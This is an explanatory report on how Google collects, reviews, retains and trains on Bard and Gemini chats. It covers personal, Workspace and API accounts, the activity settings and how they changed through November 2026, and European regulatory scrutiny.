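# How Google uses Bard and Gemini conversations to train its AI models

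## What happens to a conversation in a personal account

Gemini is Google's general-purpose chatbot. Google opened it to the public as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it in February 2024. A user types or speaks a request, sometimes attaching a file or photo, and a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting likely next words) produces the reply. Google calls the consumer product Gemini Apps. By October 2026 the name covered the website, the phone and Mac apps, and the versions of Gemini inside Chrome, Google Messages, Android Auto and Google TV, among other places.

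The Google Privacy Policy and the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice both apply to chats in an ordinary personal account. The policy applies across Google's services, and the notice supplements it for the chatbot. Google publishes the notice on a help page called the Privacy Hub, along with a long list of questions and answers. Only the Privacy Policy applies to people who use Gemini while signed out, and other terms may apply to people with work or school accounts.

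Google often rewrites its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), so every rule needs a date. The version in force in early November 2026 was dated 13 October, with answers updated on 26 October. Later in November, Google announced that users would be able to keep their chat history while refusing training, with the new settings due over the following weeks (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). These documents are evidence of what Google says it does, but outsiders can seldom test whether it does so.

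### Five different uses of one chat

When a tenant asks Gemini for help with a letter to a landlord, the model computes a reply from the tenant's words. This does not change its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Google may also store the exchange in the tenant's account. If a feature called Memory is on, Gemini can draw on that record in later chats to tailor its replies to the tenant. A human reviewer may read the exchange and rate it. Google may also train a model on the exchange, adjusting the model's parameters with the text as an example. Only training changes the model other people use, and deleting the chat afterwards does not undo that change.

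Any of these can happen without the others. A reviewer may read a chat to check for a breach of Google's terms rather than for training. Google also does not limit training to chats that people have reviewed. In October 2026 it listed training generative AI models among the uses of saved activity as a whole, but said that people review only a subset. Google does not say how much unreviewed text it uses for training, or in what form.

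### From the prompt to the reviewer

The list of what Google collects has grown a great deal. On 28 March 2023 the blogger Huffman (2023), in *Chatbot Terms of Service*, copied out the notice that Bard users then saw, which listed four items: conversations, related usage information, the user's general area, and feedback. By October 2026 the list also included uploaded files, photos and videos, shared screens, web pages passed on from the browser, and chats imported from another company's chatbot. It included recordings and transcripts from Gemini Live, the spoken mode, and everything Gemini generates, including chat summaries and the model's intermediate "thinking steps". Google also listed content that Gemini fetches from connected apps such as Gmail, and device data: identifiers, operating system, crash reports and, in the phone apps, call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and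 screen content.

Google treats some of this material differently from the rest. By default it did not use audio, or the videos and screens shared in Gemini Live, to improve its services, though it did use the transcripts of the same conversations. It said it did not train on transcripts of phone calls that Gemini places for a user. Imported chats, on the other hand, were open to training like any others. And when Gemini operated an Android app on someone's behalf, it took screenshots as it went, which trained reviewers looked at if the user had left the activity setting on. (This is the control over saving chats, which Google then called Keep Activity; it was on by default for adults.)

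Before Google stores a location with a chat, it replaces the location with a general area larger than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users. Google says it does not save in the user's activity the precise location that Gemini takes, with permission, from the user's device or browser. Gemini may also receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Google Maps, even when the user has switched off the precise location setting in the Google app. Google generalises only the location field, so if someone asks for restaurants nearby and the reply names their city, the name stays in the text of the chat.

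Google passes some saved chats to human reviewers. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024), dated 8 February with answers updated on 30 April, said that these chats were a random sample and that automated tools helped to remove identifying details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Brinkmann's *Beware* (2023) reported that Bard's help pages made the same statement about random sampling in November 2023. The October 2026 text refers only to "a subset of chats" and omits the sentence about automated tools, though this does not show that Google stopped using them.

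No version gives the share of chats that people read, as *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (anoni.net, 2026) also notes from a close reading of the help pages. The word "subset" could mean one chat in ten or one in a million. Even a single figure would not tell a given user how likely their chats are to be read, because Google reviews some chats for quality and others for safety and to enforce its terms. For safety and enforcement, Google mentions looking at interactions "flagged as problematic". Users whose chats are flagged presumably face different odds from everyone else, and turning the activity setting off does not end this type of review.

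### How a correction becomes a training example

Reviewers who work on quality judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful. Google said in 2024 that trained evaluators then suggested better replies, which it used to build "a better dataset" for its models to learn from. It called human review a "necessary step" in improving the models.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, gets a wrong answer, and a reviewer marks it as inaccurate. An evaluator then writes a correct answer, and engineers use the question and the new answer to adjust the model's parameters so that it is more likely to answer similar questions in a similar way. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning. On this description, the evaluator's words replace Gemini's, but the user's own words presumably stay in the dataset, since the model needs a question to respond to. Google also mentioned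 ratings but didn't explain how they are used in training.

Google's wording has since become vaguer here too. The 2024 text gave "using conversations to fine-tune models" as an example of the company's interest in the data. By the summer of 2026, the example was "using chats to improve models", which would cover fine-tuning and much more.

### Bard's first notices and the reaction of February 2024

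Google had people review Bard conversations from the start. In a notice that Huffman copied about a week after Bard's launch, it told users that human reviewers "read, annotate, and process" their conversations. By default, Google stored conversations with the user's account for up to 18 months. It kept reviewed conversations separately for up to three years, and did not erase them when the user deleted their Bard activity.

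A blogger's copy is weak evidence by itself, but other reports partly support it. In June 2023 Digital Trends quoted the same request that users leave out anything that could identify them or others. Fortune (2023), drawing on a Reuters report, quoted a line from a notice updated at the start of that month: "Don't include confidential or sensitive information in your Bard conversations." The coverage followed a report that Google had warned its own employees against putting confidential material into chatbots, including Bard. Brinkmann's November 2023 account also gives the three-year period.

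Even so, the press reported the terms as new when Bard became Gemini. ZDNET's *Don't tell your AI anything personal, Google warns* said that Google would keep users' conversations for three years even after they had deleted them. Gizmodo, which credited ZDNET with spotting the notice, wrote that everything a user told Gemini might stay with the company for that long. On 12 February 2024, the trade site Voicebot said in *Google Warns Gemini Users The AI Automatically Saves Conversations* that Google had "revealed" the retention period in a new support document.

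The three-year period had by then been in place for at least ten months. The coverage also obscured the fact that it applied only to reviewed chats. Gizmodo's "might" was defensible, because a user cannot tell in advance which chats a reviewer will see, but ZDNET's unqualified version was not. Google had, however, changed its request to users. In March 2023 it asked them to leave out information that could identify anyone. By February 2024 it was asking them to leave out confidential information, or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The newer wording is easier to follow for someone who wants help with a CV, but with it Google also accepts that identifying details will turn up in the chats.

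For three years this warning appeared mostly in notices and help pages, but in June 2026 it appeared inside the app. A TechRadar writer opened Gemini and found a message that began "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI" and advised users to turn off the activity setting or leave out sensitive information. The message described the same practice as Bard's launch notice. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* called the message unusually explicit for Google and reported that other users had seen it too.

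### What "disconnected" covers

Google's main assurance about review is that it disconnects chats from the accounts they came from, but the wording of that promise has narrowed. In March 2023 and February 2024, Google said that it disconnected conversations before reviewers saw or annotated them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025), dated 6 March, repeated this promise and added that reviewers included third parties. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), in the version of 29 June with answers updated on 10 August, instead says, "Chats are disconnected from your account before being sent to service providers." The October text repeats that sentence.

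Service providers are outside companies that work for Google. The same documents describe human reviewers as "including" people from those companies, which implies that some reviewers are Google's own staff. The 2026 wording does not commit Google to disconnecting chats from accounts before its own staff see them. Google may well do so anyway, and there could be ordinary reasons to treat safety investigations differently, since a team enforcing the rules against an account has to know which account it is. But the current notice, unlike the older ones, gives readers no basis to expect that every chat will be disconnected from its account before any reviewer sees it.

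Disconnecting a chat also does not remove personal details from its text. If the tenant in the earlier example typed a name, an address and the landlord's phone number, the automated tools that Google described in 2024 might have caught the phone number, but Google never said that they removed names. anoni.net states, as an inference, that typed names and addresses remain, and Brinkmann made much the same point about Bard in 2023. Google also asks people to keep confidential information out of their chats, which would make little sense if disconnection removed it. The reviewed copy may also include the user's language, device type and location information, which could help narrow down who wrote a distinctive text.

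Unlinking a chat from the user's account protects the user from being recognised by a contractor, but it also leaves them unable to delete the reviewed copy. Google has given the missing link as its reason for not erasing reviewed chats when someone deletes their activity.

### One chat, with dates

For example, an adult with a personal account and default settings chats with Gemini on 1 March 2026, and a reviewer reads the chat later that month. Under Google's notices of both March 2025 and June 2026, Google keeps the copy in the account for 18 months by default and the reviewed copy for up to three years.

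If the user does nothing, Google automatically deletes the account copy after 18 months, in September 2027. The user could have changed this period to three months, with deletion in June 2026, or to 36 months. None of these choices affects the reviewed copy, which may last until about March 2029.

Suppose the user deletes the chat on 2 April 2026, about a month after writing it. The chat disappears from their activity, but the reviewed copy may still last until about March 2029, almost three years after the deletion. If no reviewer had picked the chat, this copy would not exist. Google describes no way for the user to find out whether a reviewer picked it.

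"About" is needed because Google does not specify when the three years begin. The starting point hardly matters here, since the chat and the review both fall in March 2026. But if someone had reviewed the chat a year later, the reviewed copy would expire in March 2029 counting from the chat, or March 2030 counting from the review. Google is also inconsistent about the length. In most places it writes "up to three years", which allows earlier deletion, but in its description of the activity setting it says that data reviewed by service providers is "saved for 3 years".

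All these dates concern copies of the text. If Google had already trained a model on the chat by 2 April, deletion would come too late to keep the chat out of that model's training. Google does not explain on its pages what happens to data it has already used for training.

### Legal grounds in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a company needs a legal basis for each use it makes of personal data. Google relies on several, including its contract with the user when it answers prompts and "legitimate interests" when it uses chats to improve its models. Legitimate interests lets a company use data without asking people first if it has a genuine purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. Google says its purposes are to improve its services and develop new products. Users may have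 a right to object, and can send Google a request to do so.

Google asks for consent before it uses voice recordings, or the videos and screens shared in Gemini Live, to improve its services, and users can withdraw that consent at any time. This is why the defaults in October 2026 made an adult's typed chats available for training unless the user opted out, but excluded recordings unless the user opted in. In its 2024 notice, Google did not rely on consent for any specific use and said only that it might ask for it later.

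Whether Google can rely on legitimate interests depends partly on its safeguards, and regulators began asking about those within months of Bard's launch. On 15 June 2023 the ICO (2023), the UK's data protection authority, wrote to Google asking for its impact assessments on Bard and on PaLM 2, the language model Bard then used. It also asked for the tests of purpose, necessity and balance behind any claim of legitimate interests, and for a list of the personal data used to train PaLM 2, including any collected through Google's other services. The ICO set a deadline of 6 July and mentioned its power to compel an answer. The letter made no finding against Google.

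Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's main EU regulator, had more immediate leverage because Bard had not yet launched in the EU. In June 2023 Gizmodo reported that Google had postponed the EU launch. The deputy commissioner said the regulator had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July after making changes. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2023), these gave users more information and more control over whether Google saved their conversations, and Google agreed to carry out a review and report to the regulator after three months. Neither side appears to have published that report.

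Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2 on 12 September 2024. The inquiry concerns whether Google met any duty to assess the risks before it processed Europeans' personal data to develop the model, which is a narrower question than whether Google may train on chats at all. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. It fined Google €403 million in September 2026, but Duball, in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, reported that the case concerned location data from 2018 to 2020, before Bard existed.

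## The activity setting and how Google has changed it

Until November 2026, one switch controlled both whether Gemini users could return to old chats and whether Google could train on those chats. Google called it Gemini Apps Activity until September 2025 and Keep Activity after that. It was on by default for adults with personal accounts. In November 2026, Google began replacing it with a setting called History and a separate choice about training.

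### One switch for history and training

A Google help page from when the setting had its old name explained that users could choose "Turn off" or "Turn off and delete activity". Choosing only "Turn off" left every earlier chat in the account, and Google's promise not to train on chats covered only future ones. New chats no longer appeared in the user's activity, but Google kept them with the account for up to 72 hours.

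Turning the setting off also disabled many of Gemini's features. Under the rules of October 2026, when Keep Activity was off, Gemini could not use Gmail, Drive or the rest of Google Workspace, carry out tasks in a remote browser, or place calls from a smartwatch. It also used only the last 24 hours of a chat when replying, so someone who had spent a week planning a house move with it would have had to repeat the earlier details. Turning the setting back on restored Gemini's access to the apps the user had previously connected.

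Google can only train on chats it has kept, but it can keep a chat for the user's benefit without training on it. Until November 2026, it did not offer that option to adults with personal accounts.

### The July 2025 email

In July 2025 Google told Android users by email that Gemini would soon work with Phone, Messages and WhatsApp whether the activity setting was on or off. Some readers took this to mean that Google would soon give Gemini access to their calls and messages even if they had opted out.

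Google replied that the change gave users more choice. HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* broadly accepted this but criticized the email as unclear. Before the change, people who turned the setting off lost their history and could no longer ask Gemini to call someone or send a message. Afterwards they could make these requests without agreeing to long-term storage or training.

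PPC Land's *google gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* viewed the change less favorably and grouped it with others that users had to reverse by hand. Both views have some merit. Users who wanted Gemini's help with calls but no saved history were better off. Users who had relied on the activity setting to keep Gemini out of their phone apps now needed a different control, and by October 2026 Google was directing them to a separate page for disconnecting apps.

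The email did not announce training on people's WhatsApp messages. But when a user dictates a message to Gemini, the text becomes part of a chat, which Google kept for 72 hours even with the setting off. Gemini also uses the phone's call and message logs and contacts to choose an app and find the right person.

### Uploads, temporary chats and recordings

Google announced a larger set of changes in August 2025, in an email that a blogger reposted as *important updates in gemini apps* (2025). It renamed the setting Keep Activity. From 2 September, if the setting was on, Google could use a sample of people's uploads, including files and photos, to improve its services.

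Google had already mentioned fine-tuning on conversations in February 2024, although PPC Land's headline could suggest that training on chats was also new. PPC Land was right that Google had again chosen an opt-out, so people who ignored the email were included. The word "sample" later disappeared from at least part of Google's explanation. In October 2026 Google said that, with Keep Activity on, a photo or video shared from a gallery app "is used to improve Google services with the help of human reviewers". This may only be looser wording, since Google also said that people review a subset of chats.

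The same email introduced temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's recent chats or activity. Google said it would not use them to personalise later chats or to train models, and would keep them for 72 hours to respond to the user and for safety. Users could therefore leave the main setting on and exclude a single conversation, such as one about a medical result, as long as they thought to do so before starting it.

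Audio recordings, and the video and screens that people share in Gemini Live, have a separate control from typed chats and transcripts. It is off by default. According to Google, turning it on covers recordings already stored in the user's activity as well as future ones, while turning it off affects only future ones. Someone who turns it on briefly may therefore let Google use months of earlier audio, and Google gives no indication that turning it off again withdraws what it has already used. Google Home speakers have their own control for the same purpose, which this setting does not change.

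The new name spread slowly. Nine months after the renaming, the warning that TechRadar's writer saw still referred to "Gemini Apps activity", and he had to explain that the term had little to do with apps in the ordinary sense. In October 2026, Google's help pages called the switch "Keep activity" but still called the page where users found it "Gemini Apps activity".

### Complaints about the bundle

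A TechRadar writer meant to turn the setting off but left it on after finding out what he would lose. He wrote that he was "stuck with" letting Google's staff review his chats. He pointed out that ChatGPT users can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep all their saved conversations, and said users should not have to make the trade-off Google requires.

A paying subscriber made the same complaint on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Feature Request*. The subscriber wanted to keep the list of past conversations while refusing training, and wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already allowed this. The post described tying the two together as a serious obstacle for researchers and developers with proprietary projects, who need a long record of their work and have good reason to keep it out of a training set.

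These two users' cases show why the number of people who left the setting on would be poor evidence of consent to training. Some of those people wanted their history, or Gemini's access to their email, and could not have either without also allowing training. Two cases do not show how many people left the setting on reluctantly.

### The separation of November 2026

Google announced on 16 November 2026 that it would separate the two choices. History now controls whether and for how long Google saves chats in the account, and a separate setting controls whether Google trains generative models on their text and attachments. *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA* (Aubard, 2026) reported that the change would apply worldwide and called it a useful advance, but expressed a reservation about chats saved while history is off. *You can soon block Google's AI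 from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google plans something similar for Search history.

Aubard's reservation was about the other half of the announcement, that Google will keep future chats for around two months instead of 72 hours when History is off. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, calculated that this is about 20 times as long. Google's quoted statements mention only chats with History off. The longer period very probably applies to temporary chats too, because they had the same 72-hour limit and Google's help pages covered both kinds of chat in one answer.

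Google gave safety as its reason. It wrote that it was continuing to invest in protecting users and Gemini "as AI systems get smarter". It said it would use the saved chats to respond to people, process their feedback, and protect Google, its users and the public. When Dellinger asked why this required a longer period, Google declined to comment and referred him to the same blog post.

A company could have a good reason for such a change. Someone planning a fraud or an attack may spread the work over weeks, and investigators who find one suspicious chat will want to see the earlier ones. But Google has not made this argument publicly. Its earlier explanation, in October 2026, gave the example of keeping chats for 72 hours so that they would be available after a system failure, which does not explain keeping them for two months.

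Dellinger reported that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and Anthropic keeps Claude conversations for 30 days by default, though both may keep some for longer. Google's retention period used to be much shorter than its main competitors' and is now about twice as long.

The change helps people who wanted to keep their history without contributing to training. It is worse for those who had turned Keep Activity off so that Google would hold as little as possible, because their future chats will automatically stay on Google's systems for two months. In October 2026, the shortest automatic deletion period with the setting on was three months, so turning History off may now shorten storage by only about a month. A user who leaves History on, refuses training and deletes each chat by hand might remove the account copy sooner, although Google reserves the right to keep some data longer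 for security and to prevent abuse.

The table compares the choices for an adult with a personal account, assuming the user sends no feedback. In every case, Google may keep chats that people have reviewed for up to three years.

| Choice | Training on text and uploads | Visible history | How long Google keeps the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** Keep Activity on | Yes | Yes | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice |
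| **Before:** Keep Activity off | No | No | 72 hours |
| **Before:** temporary chat | No | No | 72 hours |
| **After:** History on, training on | Yes | Yes | 18 months by default, with the same alternatives |
| **After:** History on, training off | No | Yes | 18 months by default, with the same alternatives |
| **After:** History off | No | No | Around two months |
| **After:** temporary chat | No | No | Very probably around two months |

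The "after" rows apply only once the new settings reach an account. HelenTech's *Google、Gemini アプリで履歴の保存と AI モデルの学習への利用を個別に設定可能に。今後数週間で展開* reported that its writer still saw the old Keep Activity switch on 17 November and that Google would notify users by email.

### Who starts with training on

The early reports disagreed about the new defaults. McNeal wrote that Google had turned both training and history off by default, which would mean that Google trained only on the chats of people who had opted in. HelenTech, relying on the news site 9to5Google, described a narrower rule, under which both settings are off for people who already had Keep Activity off.

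The narrower rule is much more likely to be right. In the passage that Dellinger quotes, Google describes the new choice as "opting out" of training, which users would not need to do if training were already off. Dellinger also writes that History saves chats for 18 months unless the user changes the period. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* reports that Google's help pages, checked on 8 November, still listed Keep Activity as on by default for adults. If Google had then switched history off for everyone, Gemini would have stopped saving chats for people who had never touched the setting, and that would probably have been the headline.

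The confusion may come from McNeal's article, which reproduces Google's instructions for turning the settings on, including what to do "if History is off". Those steps apply to someone who starts with History off and do not show that everyone starts that way.

Adults who had Keep Activity on probably start with both History and training on, and have to opt out of training themselves. The same is likely true for new adult accounts, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from the old default and Google's references to opting out. The parts of Google's announcement that Dellinger quotes do not settle either case.

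People who turn History on after it has been off seem to get a real opt-in. In the steps McNeal reproduces, they have to tick a box beside "Chat content including text & uploads" before Google may train on that material, and a different box for audio and Live recordings. Because text and uploads share one box, people can't allow training on typed questions without also allowing it on photographs they upload.

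### What switching off does not stop

Google has never offered a setting that limits its use of a chat to producing the reply. Under the October 2026 rules, three other uses continued when Keep Activity was off, and Google's November wording still includes at least two of them, feedback and safety.

Feedback is the easiest exception to trigger by accident. Google said in October that when someone with the setting off sends feedback, it collects the feedback along with context that can include the person's last 24 hours of chats and any uploads and connected-app data in them. A user who reports a bad recipe in the evening could therefore also submit that morning's chat about a worrying blood test. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. The three-year limit for reviewed chats also applies to it.

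Google is less clear about feedback on temporary chats. It said without qualification that it does not train on these chats, but it also said it keeps them partly to process feedback, so a cautious user would not send feedback from a temporary chat.

Safety review also continues when Keep Activity is off. By 5 May 2026, Google was saying that it used these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". In the explanation that HotHardware quoted in July 2025, Google had said that it kept such chats for 72 hours to provide the service, "maintain its safety and security" and process feedback. That explanation did not mention human reviewers, so people who turned the setting off in 2025 to keep strangers from reading their chats could not have learned from it that someone might still read them. Google may have been describing an existing practice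 more fully in 2026, or it may have started a new one.

The longer storage period will also let a reviewer looking into possible abuse go back about two months, instead of three days, through the chats of a user with the setting off. Those chats would be available for longer if a government made a valid legal demand for them.

The line between safety work and training is also unclear. Google listed "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm. A safety classifier is a model that sorts requests or replies into acceptable and unacceptable, and developers usually build one by training it on examples. Google says it does not use chats to train its AI models when the setting is off and the user sends no feedback, but its notice does not make clear whether it may use those chats to update a classifier. If it may, the effect on privacy would probably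 be smaller than if the chats trained a chatbot, which can reproduce text, but Google's promise not to "train our AI models" would not cover safety classifiers.

Google's exception for anonymised data is harder still to assess because Google did not describe the data. In May 2026 it said that "the settings in Gemini Apps Activity" did not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. By October it had broadened the phrase to "Your Gemini settings". Its description could cover counts of how many people ask for help with tax forms, which would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. It could also cover rewritten chats with the names removed, which could reveal much more and which Google could in principle use for training. Google offers users no way to refuse this processing.

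## Work, school and paid accounts

When people use Gemini through an employer or a school, the organisation's contract with Google determines whether Google may train on their chats. These accounts are part of Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and other tools for organisations. The contract is much stricter than the terms for personal accounts.

### The promise to organisations

The contract protects "customer data", and the customer is the organisation, not the individual user. Customer data includes the emails, documents and other files that the organisation stores in Workspace. In its privacy hub for Workspace customers, dated 6 October 2026, Google also counts users' prompts as customer data. In contract terms dated 16 July 2026, Google also includes Gemini's responses.

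Those terms bar Google from using customer data to train or fine-tune the generative models behind Workspace's AI features without the "Customer's prior permission or instruction". Gemini can still read a document to summarise it.

Google words the promise slightly differently in the privacy hub, ruling out training "outside your domain" (the set of accounts one organisation manages) without permission. This wording could allow Google to train a model on an organisation's data for that organisation alone, though Google does not describe such a model. The contract clause does not include the "outside your domain" qualification, but it restricts only generative models, so it would not cover a spam filter. Another part of the agreement, the Cloud Data Processing Addendum, allows Google to process customer data only on the organisation's instructions.

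Google also says content is not "human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside the customer's domain without permission. This could rule out all human review, or only review that feeds into training. Unlike the consumer notice, the Workspace hub does not mention human review for safety. But the contract lets Google suspend a customer's access to the AI features over suspected misuse, and staff might need to read some chats to confirm the misuse.

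Google says that independent auditors test its Workspace practices against standards that include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover security, and ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages AI systems. Such auditors check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. This makes a broken promise less likely, but they do not trace whether a particular document was used to train a model.

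### Which accounts and services qualify

The hub covers Gemini in Workspace apps such as Gmail, Docs, Drive and Meet; the Gemini app on the web, on phones and in Chrome; and Gemini Notebook, a research tool formerly called NotebookLM. It applies only if the organisation has "a qualifying edition" of Workspace. Google does not list those editions there, saying only that the Gemini app is a core service (one the Workspace agreement covers) in "most" editions.

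Google's hub covers Gemini for Education, a version of the app for schools and universities, and Gemini Notebook when used with Workspace for Education. Under the contract, a school may let under-18s use both products in three editions: Education Fundamentals, Standard and Plus.

Someone at a small firm therefore cannot tell from the hub alone whether their account qualifies, and would have to ask whoever manages the firm's subscription. In the consumer notice, Google also leaves this unclear, saying only that work and school accounts "may" have different terms.

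Coverage also varies within a qualifying account. If a user connects another company's app to Gemini, different terms govern that app. Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Chrome have the same promise about training as the rest, but in October 2026 neither had the SOC or ISO certifications that Google cites for Gemini in general. Gemini Notebook also copies each file a user adds from Drive, and the organisation's sharing settings do not apply to the copy.

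### What "permission" can mean

Only the organisation can permit training, and Google does not explain in the hub how an organisation would do so. One possible route is the contract's rules on unfinished features, which Google labels "Beta", "Preview", "Experimental" or something similar. When an organisation uses such a feature, Google may use the data that passes through it, including personal data, to develop and improve the feature and any Google products used with it. The contract's confidentiality provisions still apply.

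The phrase "develop and improve" is broad enough to include training generative models, though Google does not say that it permits this. The contract treats these rules as part of the organisation's instructions to Google. A law firm that turns on a beta feature may therefore have weaker protection than one that waits for the finished version. Government bodies, other than public schools and universities, may use only test data with unfinished features unless Google agrees otherwise in writing. No customer may put health records protected by US law into these features.

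Google limits its use of feedback more tightly in Workspace than in personal accounts. Google says it does not use Workspace users' feedback to train the generative models that support Workspace. It uses the feedback to measure satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features, and may keep it for up to 18 months. When a user reports a bad answer in Gmail, Docs or another Workspace app, they also send the prompt, the reply and any emails or documents Gemini drew on, if the boxes for sharing them "remain selected". That wording suggests the boxes are ticked by default. In July 2026 Google revised this part of the hub to cover new "data donation flows", but does not explain what a data donation is.

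### What administrators control

An organisation's administrators can switch off the Gemini app, which is on by default. They also decide whether it saves conversations, and whether it deletes them after 3, 18 (the default) or 36 months. If they turn history off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, according to the October 2026 hub. Saving history doesn't affect training, so Workspace users could already keep their history without Google training on it, an option personal users got only in November 2026.

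Gemini's side panel in Gmail, Docs and similar apps keeps a separate history in each app. Administrators can have Google delete inactive conversations after three months to three years, or keep them indefinitely. Gemini Notebook keeps uploaded files and notebooks after a session ends, but not prompts and replies.

Administrators gained two more controls on 16 June 2026, according to Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026). Temporary chats and conversation deletion are both on by default in the Gemini app, and administrators can switch either off for everyone or for particular groups. Google said both features were available to all Workspace customers. However, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* reported in November that temporary chats did not work on work and school accounts. Google's announcement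 is the better evidence of what it offers, but some accounts may not have received temporary chats.

Neither control guarantees that a chat is deleted. If the organisation uses Google Vault, which keeps records a company may need in a dispute or investigation, Vault's retention rules override the user's choice. Administrators can also view logs of how people use Gemini. An employee who asks Gemini about a health problem through a work account therefore has more privacy from Google than in a personal account, but may have less from their employer.

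### Paying for a personal plan

People can also pay for Gemini themselves by subscribing to a Google AI plan, but their accounts remain personal accounts, not Workspace accounts. In its October 2026 consumer notice, Google mentions paid plans only to say that it collects information about the subscription. The notice's descriptions of training and human review include no exception for subscribers. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* infers that the same rules apply to free and paid users, but notes that Google has not said so directly. The inference is sound, since the notice covers signed-in personal accounts generally and Google would have good reason to advertise an exception.

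Some subscribers expected more for their money. On 4 November 2026, a post about Google training on paid users' chats started a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In *Feature Request*, the subscriber who wanted history without training asked why "premium users" had to choose between the two. In *What all data is being used for training*, another subscriber had turned off the activity setting, then stopped using Gemini because they found it useless without a history. They still used Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but could not find out what Google trained on there.

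The training choice that McNeal reported in November deals with the loss of history but does not give subscribers an exclusion for paying.

### Paid and unpaid use of the API

For developers, by contrast, a billing account changes the rules. The Gemini API lets programmers send requests to Google's models from their own software, and Google AI Studio is a website where they can try the models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in force since 23 March 2026, divide both into paid and unpaid services. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, had recorded no change to Google's document by 21 October.

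Google may use prompts, files and replies from unpaid use to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read and annotate them after Google disconnects them from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information in unpaid use. Google does not use prompts or replies from paid use to improve its products, but it logs them for a limited time to detect violations of its rules and meet legal requirements.

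Google counts an API request as paid if it goes through a project linked to an active billing account. On its billing page, Google lists keeping prompts from being used for product improvement as one reason to leave the free tier, and the next tier up requires only a linked billing account. AI Studio can count as a paid service even when it is free to use, if the user's account has access to a project with active billing or is a Workspace enterprise account.

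In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data rules to developers' unpaid use as well. Developers anywhere must use the paid service if they offer their apps to people in those places. Elsewhere, an app may run on the unpaid API, and its users may not realise that Google can use what they type.

### The same contract in four places

Suppose a consultant in the United States pastes a client's confidential contract into Gemini and asks for a summary. The table shows what could happen to the text under the terms in force in October 2026 if the consultant keeps the default settings, gives no feedback and uses no unfinished features.

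| Where the consultant pastes it | Can Google train on it? | Can reviewers read it? | How long does Google keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free personal account | Yes | Yes | 18 months; up to three years if reviewed |
| Paid personal account | Yes | Yes | 18 months; up to three years if reviewed |
| Covered Workspace account | Not without the organisation's permission | Not for training without permission | 18 months, unless administrators choose otherwise |
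| Unpaid API | Yes, under a broad right to develop machine-learning technologies | Yes | The API terms set no general limit |

The consultant could reach three of these outcomes from the same address, gemini.google.com, depending on which account was signed in. Pasting the contract into a personal account might breach the client's confidentiality clause even if Google never used the text, because the consultant would have given it to a company that reserves the right to use it. The consultant could opt out of training in a personal account, but would have to do so before pasting.

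If the consultant worked in London, Google would apply its paid API rules to the unpaid API, but the two personal accounts would still allow training by default. Google does not explain why it gives free API requests from British developers more protection than chats from British subscribers.

### Why organisations get better terms

Organisations' legal duties are a better explanation than payment for why Google excludes some accounts from training. Pupils with school accounts get the exclusion without paying, while paying Google AI subscribers do not get it. Hospitals have to protect patients' records and schools have to protect pupils' records, so neither could easily use a service that might train on them. Under European data protection law, the organisation usually decides how to use the data and Google follows its instructions, but Google makes those decisions itself for personal accounts.

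Bargaining power probably matters too. A company with thousands of employees has lawyers who read the terms, and it can take its business to Microsoft, whereas an individual can either accept Google's terms or stop using Gemini.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) found a similar division across the industry. They examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They classified them by hand, using categories based largely on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot because its privacy policies did not address this. Anthropic had switched to training by default only shortly before publication.

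The study found that Google trained on chats and uploaded documents by default, but on the chats of 13-to-18-year-olds only if they opted in. It found no statement from Google on whether it removes personal details before training, whereas Microsoft said that it removed names, phone numbers and other identifiers. In the study's text, Google offered no clear way to opt out and might train on uploaded images, but the tables list a clear opt-out and no training on images. Google did offer an opt-out, as part of the activity setting.

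King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which businesses have privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. Their evidence is stronger for the consumer tier because they selected policies for consumer chatbots and did not compare business contracts in the same detail. They write that "paying customers" get privacy by default, but people who pay for a personal Google AI plan do not. Because they studied policies, their findings show what companies permit themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

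Critics mainly object that most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they cannot see. People also tell chatbots more than they would type into a search box, so someone asking about an illness may explain how they caught it. A company's lawyers can spot and refuse a training clause, but a teenager or a worried patient may not know it exists. Another reason for complaint is that Google's API terms let it use content from developers on the unpaid service to improve its enterprise products, whose customers keep their own content out of training.

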